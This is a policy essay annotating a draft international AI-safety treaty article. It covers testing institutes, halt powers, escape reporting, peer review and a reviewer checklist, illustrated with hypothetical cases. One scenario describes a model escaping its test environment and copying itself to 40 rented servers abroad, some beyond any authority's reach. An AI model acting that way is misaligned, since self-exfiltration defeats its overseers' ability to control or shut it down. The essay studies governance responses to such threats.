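> *3. Institute.* Within 12 months, each Party shall establish or designate an institute, alone or with other Parties, to test frontier models. The institute shall choose some of its own tests, keep a numbered register of all of them, and send its findings unedited to the committee and the legislature.

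Reviewers can use the numbered register to notice a missing result.

> *4. Powers.* Before it ratifies, each Party shall have laws that:
>
> (a) oblige developers to report within two hours of discovering that a model is outside their control;
>
> (b) give the institute access to unreleased models and training records;
>
> (c) let a named authority halt the training or use of a model immediately, subject to court review within 14 days.
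>
> A breach of this agreement's limits shall be sufficient ground for a halt. The laws shall refer to those limits, including any later amendments by the Parties.

This should prevent the long gap between appointment and legislation that the chemical convention suffered, though some states will take longer to join.

> *5. Term.* The director shall serve a single term of seven years. A Party may dismiss the director only if it gives its legislature and the secretariat written reasons 60 days in advance.

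Like staggered terms on a board, a long single term means that a new government usually inherits someone it did not choose.

> *6. Money.* Each Party shall give the institute its own budget line, sufficient for the tests that this agreement requires. A Party that intends to cut the budget by more than 10 percent in a year shall give notice under paragraph 8.

Other governments can check a percentage, while a promise of "sufficient" money on its own invites an endless argument.

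> *7. Warnings.* A Party that learns that a model could cause serious harm in another Party's territory shall inform the other Party within seven days, or within one hour if the model is outside its developer's control. It may withhold details that would help someone misuse the model, but shall disclose that the danger exists and what kind it is.

A government can protect a dangerous method without hiding the danger itself.

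> *8. Changes.* A Party shall give the secretariat 180 days' notice before it abolishes, merges or renames any of these bodies, or changes a body's mandate. The old body shall continue its work until a successor has the same powers and comparable staff and money.

Other Parties can then object while the staff are still in their jobs.

> *9. Peer review.* Every two years, and within 60 days of any notice under paragraph 8, specialists from three other Parties shall visit these bodies, read the register, interview staff in private and publish a report.

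The visits are compulsory because self-assessment and voluntary evaluation have proved weak under international health rules. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* reports that critics routinely challenge the reliability of countries' self-assessments and that few countries volunteer for outside evaluation.

> *10. Penalty.* A Party that has not corrected a serious breach within 90 days of such a report shall lose its vote and its place in joint testing, unless all the other Parties agree otherwise. The others shall continue to send it warnings.

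Cutting off warnings would endanger people who had no part in the breach.

### A new government abolishes the institute

Suppose that a new government in Country A announces on 1 February 2029 that it will close the testing institute on 31 March. Under paragraph 8, the earliest lawful date is 31 July, so the closure would come 122 days too soon. Other Parties can object immediately. They only have to cite the dates, and don't have to prove that the government wants to weaken safety.

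The same rule would have delayed the American institute's new name and aims, announced on 3 June 2025, until 30 November.

A more careful government in Country A would give the full notice and name its standards agency as the successor. On 31 July it transfers the legal powers, the budget and all 120 posts. But 80 of the testers have already resigned, because few specialists will wait six months to find out whether they still have a job. The government can argue that 120 funded posts are "comparable staff", even if most are empty. The early peer review helps here, because the reviewers have to arrive by 2 April and can report the first resignations almost four months before the transfer. A better draft would count the people employed rather than the posts funded. It would also let the director finish the seven-year term at the successor body, since paragraph 5 protects the director from dismissal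 but doesn't help if the job is abolished.

The penalty works best against countries that depend on the other Parties. If Country A has no frontier developers, losing its place in joint testing would deprive it of results that it can't easily replace. If it is home to the leading developers, the other Parties would lose more than it would, and they might all agree to waive the penalty. Country A could also withdraw from the treaty. The article would then have achieved little beyond making the government explain itself in public.

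### A developer reports an escape at night

In this case Country B has an official on call, and a developer there loses control of a model in the early hours of Sunday 15 July 2029.

| Time | What happens | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 00:10 | An engineer discovers that the model has left its test environment | The developer must report by 02:10 |
| 01:40 | The developer calls the official | The official must warn any threatened Party by 02:40 |
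| 02:05 | The institute's duty tester reads the logs and finds copies on 40 rented servers in three other countries | The developer must give the institute access |
| 02:25 | The official warns two of the countries; the third has not joined the treaty | Country B has met its deadline |
| 02:50 | The national authority orders the developer to shut down every copy it controls | A court must review the order by 29 July |

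The article works well here because the law already names the person who can order a halt, so no one has to wait for the committee to meet. The official also sends the warning before anyone has worked out how the model escaped. Both steps depend on the official answering the phone, which only regular drills of the incident channel can test in advance.

The first problem is that the two-hour limit starts at discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time than a careful one. The logs show that the model left at 21:00 on Friday, about 27 hours before anyone noticed. Negotiators could fix the problem by requiring developers to monitor every test environment continuously and to report any gap in the monitoring.

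The second problem is harder. The order from Country B's authority doesn't apply to any of the 40 rented servers. The two countries that have joined can use their own powers to switch off 34 of them, but the other six are in the third country. The official can ask the company that owns those six to help, and a responsible company probably would. If it refuses, the treaty provides no remedy, and the model may copy itself again before anyone finds another way to switch them off.

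### A security ministry withholds a test result

On 3 September 2029, Country C's institute finds that a new model, with its safeguards removed, can complete 9 of 12 simulated attacks on electricity grids. The institute records the test in its register as number 212. Country D, a rival that has also joined the treaty, uses the same grid equipment, so Country C must inform it by 10 September. On 5 September, Country C's security ministry classifies the result because it wants to keep the weakness in the equipment for its own use.

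If the ministry obeys the article, Country D learns within the week that a model can attack electricity grids. It doesn't learn how, but it can tell its grid operators to disconnect control systems from the internet and look for intruders.

If the ministry forbids the official to send anything, Country D can't tell whether the test found no problem or the ministry blocked the finding. Country C's legislators have received the finding, but secrecy rules may prevent them from speaking about it. Suppose the next peer review takes place in March 2030, and the reviewers see an entry for test 212 and ask what it found. If the ministry refuses to answer, the reviewers can publish the refusal, and Country D will draw its own conclusions. But six months will have passed by then, and thousands of customers may be using the model.

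The register covers only the institute, so the ministry could avoid the reviewers by running the test in its own laboratory. This is a serious gap, since the American government already does much of its classified testing outside its civilian centre. A stronger draft would require a register from every public body that tests frontier models. Officials determined to hide a test could still leave it out, and other Parties would then depend on a whistleblower or their own spies to find out.

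The article would be even weaker if Countries C and D were the only Parties. There would be no other Parties to send reviewers, though the article needs three, and if one rival penalized the other, it would look like an ordinary quarrel. The two governments could invite specialists from a country they both trust, but they would have to agree on that country before their first dispute.

### A checklist for outside reviewers

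A university, a newspaper or a foreign parliament can check much of this without anyone's permission. The OPCW's seven minimum measures are a good model because most of them can be checked as matters of fact, such as whether the law sets penalties and whether it covers citizens abroad. The questions below follow the sample article. For each one, a reviewer gives two points if public evidence shows that the state meets the requirement, one if it shows that the state partly meets it, and none if the state doesn't meet it or there is no public evidence. The maximum score is 24.

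| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Has the state named an official and a deputy? | The secretariat's list and its last update |
| Does the committee cover all four functions? | Its published membership or terms of reference |
| Does the institute test models before their release? | Its reports and the developers' own safety reports |
| Can the institute demand unreleased models and training records? | The text of the law |
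| Can a named authority halt training immediately? | The text of the law |
| Must developers report an escape within two hours? | The text of the law |
| Does the law follow changes in the treaty's limits automatically? | The text of the law |
| Does the director have a fixed term, and did the last one finish it? | The law, and the dates of appointment and departure |
| Does the institute have its own budget line, without unannounced cuts of more than 10 percent? | Budgets and audited accounts for several years |
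| Has the institute published a finding that was unwelcome to its government or a national company? | Its reports and press coverage |
| Did the government give 180 days' notice of the last change? | The secretariat's notices and the date of the change |
| Has the government replied to the latest peer review? | The review and the reply |

A state could score 20 without the power to demand a model or to halt one, so a reviewer should fail any state that scores zero on either question, whatever its total. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, would do well on testing and publication but score zero for legal access to models.

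Evidence also goes out of date. The OPCW generally leaves a country's status unchanged when the country doesn't answer its annual request, and 57 of the 193 Parties did not answer in 2025. A law that a government reported ten years ago can therefore still count in its favour. A reviewer should date each answer and remove its points if nobody has confirmed it for two years.

The OPCW reported that a number of countries lack a complete overview of their own chemical weapons laws, partly because ministries don't tell the National Authority about changes. Officials who must report regularly to the legislature have to collect this information. British law requires such a report every year, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers declarations, inspections and licensing. A similar report on AI could put the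 answers to several of the checklist's questions in one place.

A low score doesn't prove that a state has broken the treaty, because the state may have a capable institute and a secretive government. This is a real possibility in China. The reviewer should publish the reason for each zero so that the government can respond with a document if it has one.

### What only inspection or intelligence could reveal

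A state can score well and still be cheating. Syria had a National Authority for chemical weapons under Bashar al-Assad, whose government fell in December 2024. Since March 2025, OPCW teams have visited 20 locations there and taken 19 samples, and at least two of the locations visited in 2025 may be sites that Syria should have declared (OPCW, 2026). In January 2026 the National Authority, now under a new government, gave the teams 34 boxes holding more than 50,000 pages. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), the new authorities amended the country's declaration that June to add facilities and munitions that Assad's government had never listed.

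Russia has a National Authority too. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* cites a July 2025 conclusion by Dutch and German intelligence services that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine. A reviewer who read only Russia's laws would have missed this.

Inspectors with legal access could find out whether the chips in a declared data centre are doing what its owner reports. They could compare the institute's register with the computers' logs, and ask testers in private whether anyone had told them to drop a finding. They could also watch the authority order a practice halt and measure how long the training run takes to stop.

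Inspectors can do this only at sites they know about. They would probably miss a secret training run inside an ordinary commercial data centre, a minister's spoken order to suppress a result, or a stolen model on a military network. Other governments would need an informant or an intercepted message to discover these, and might then have to choose between exposing the violation and protecting their source.
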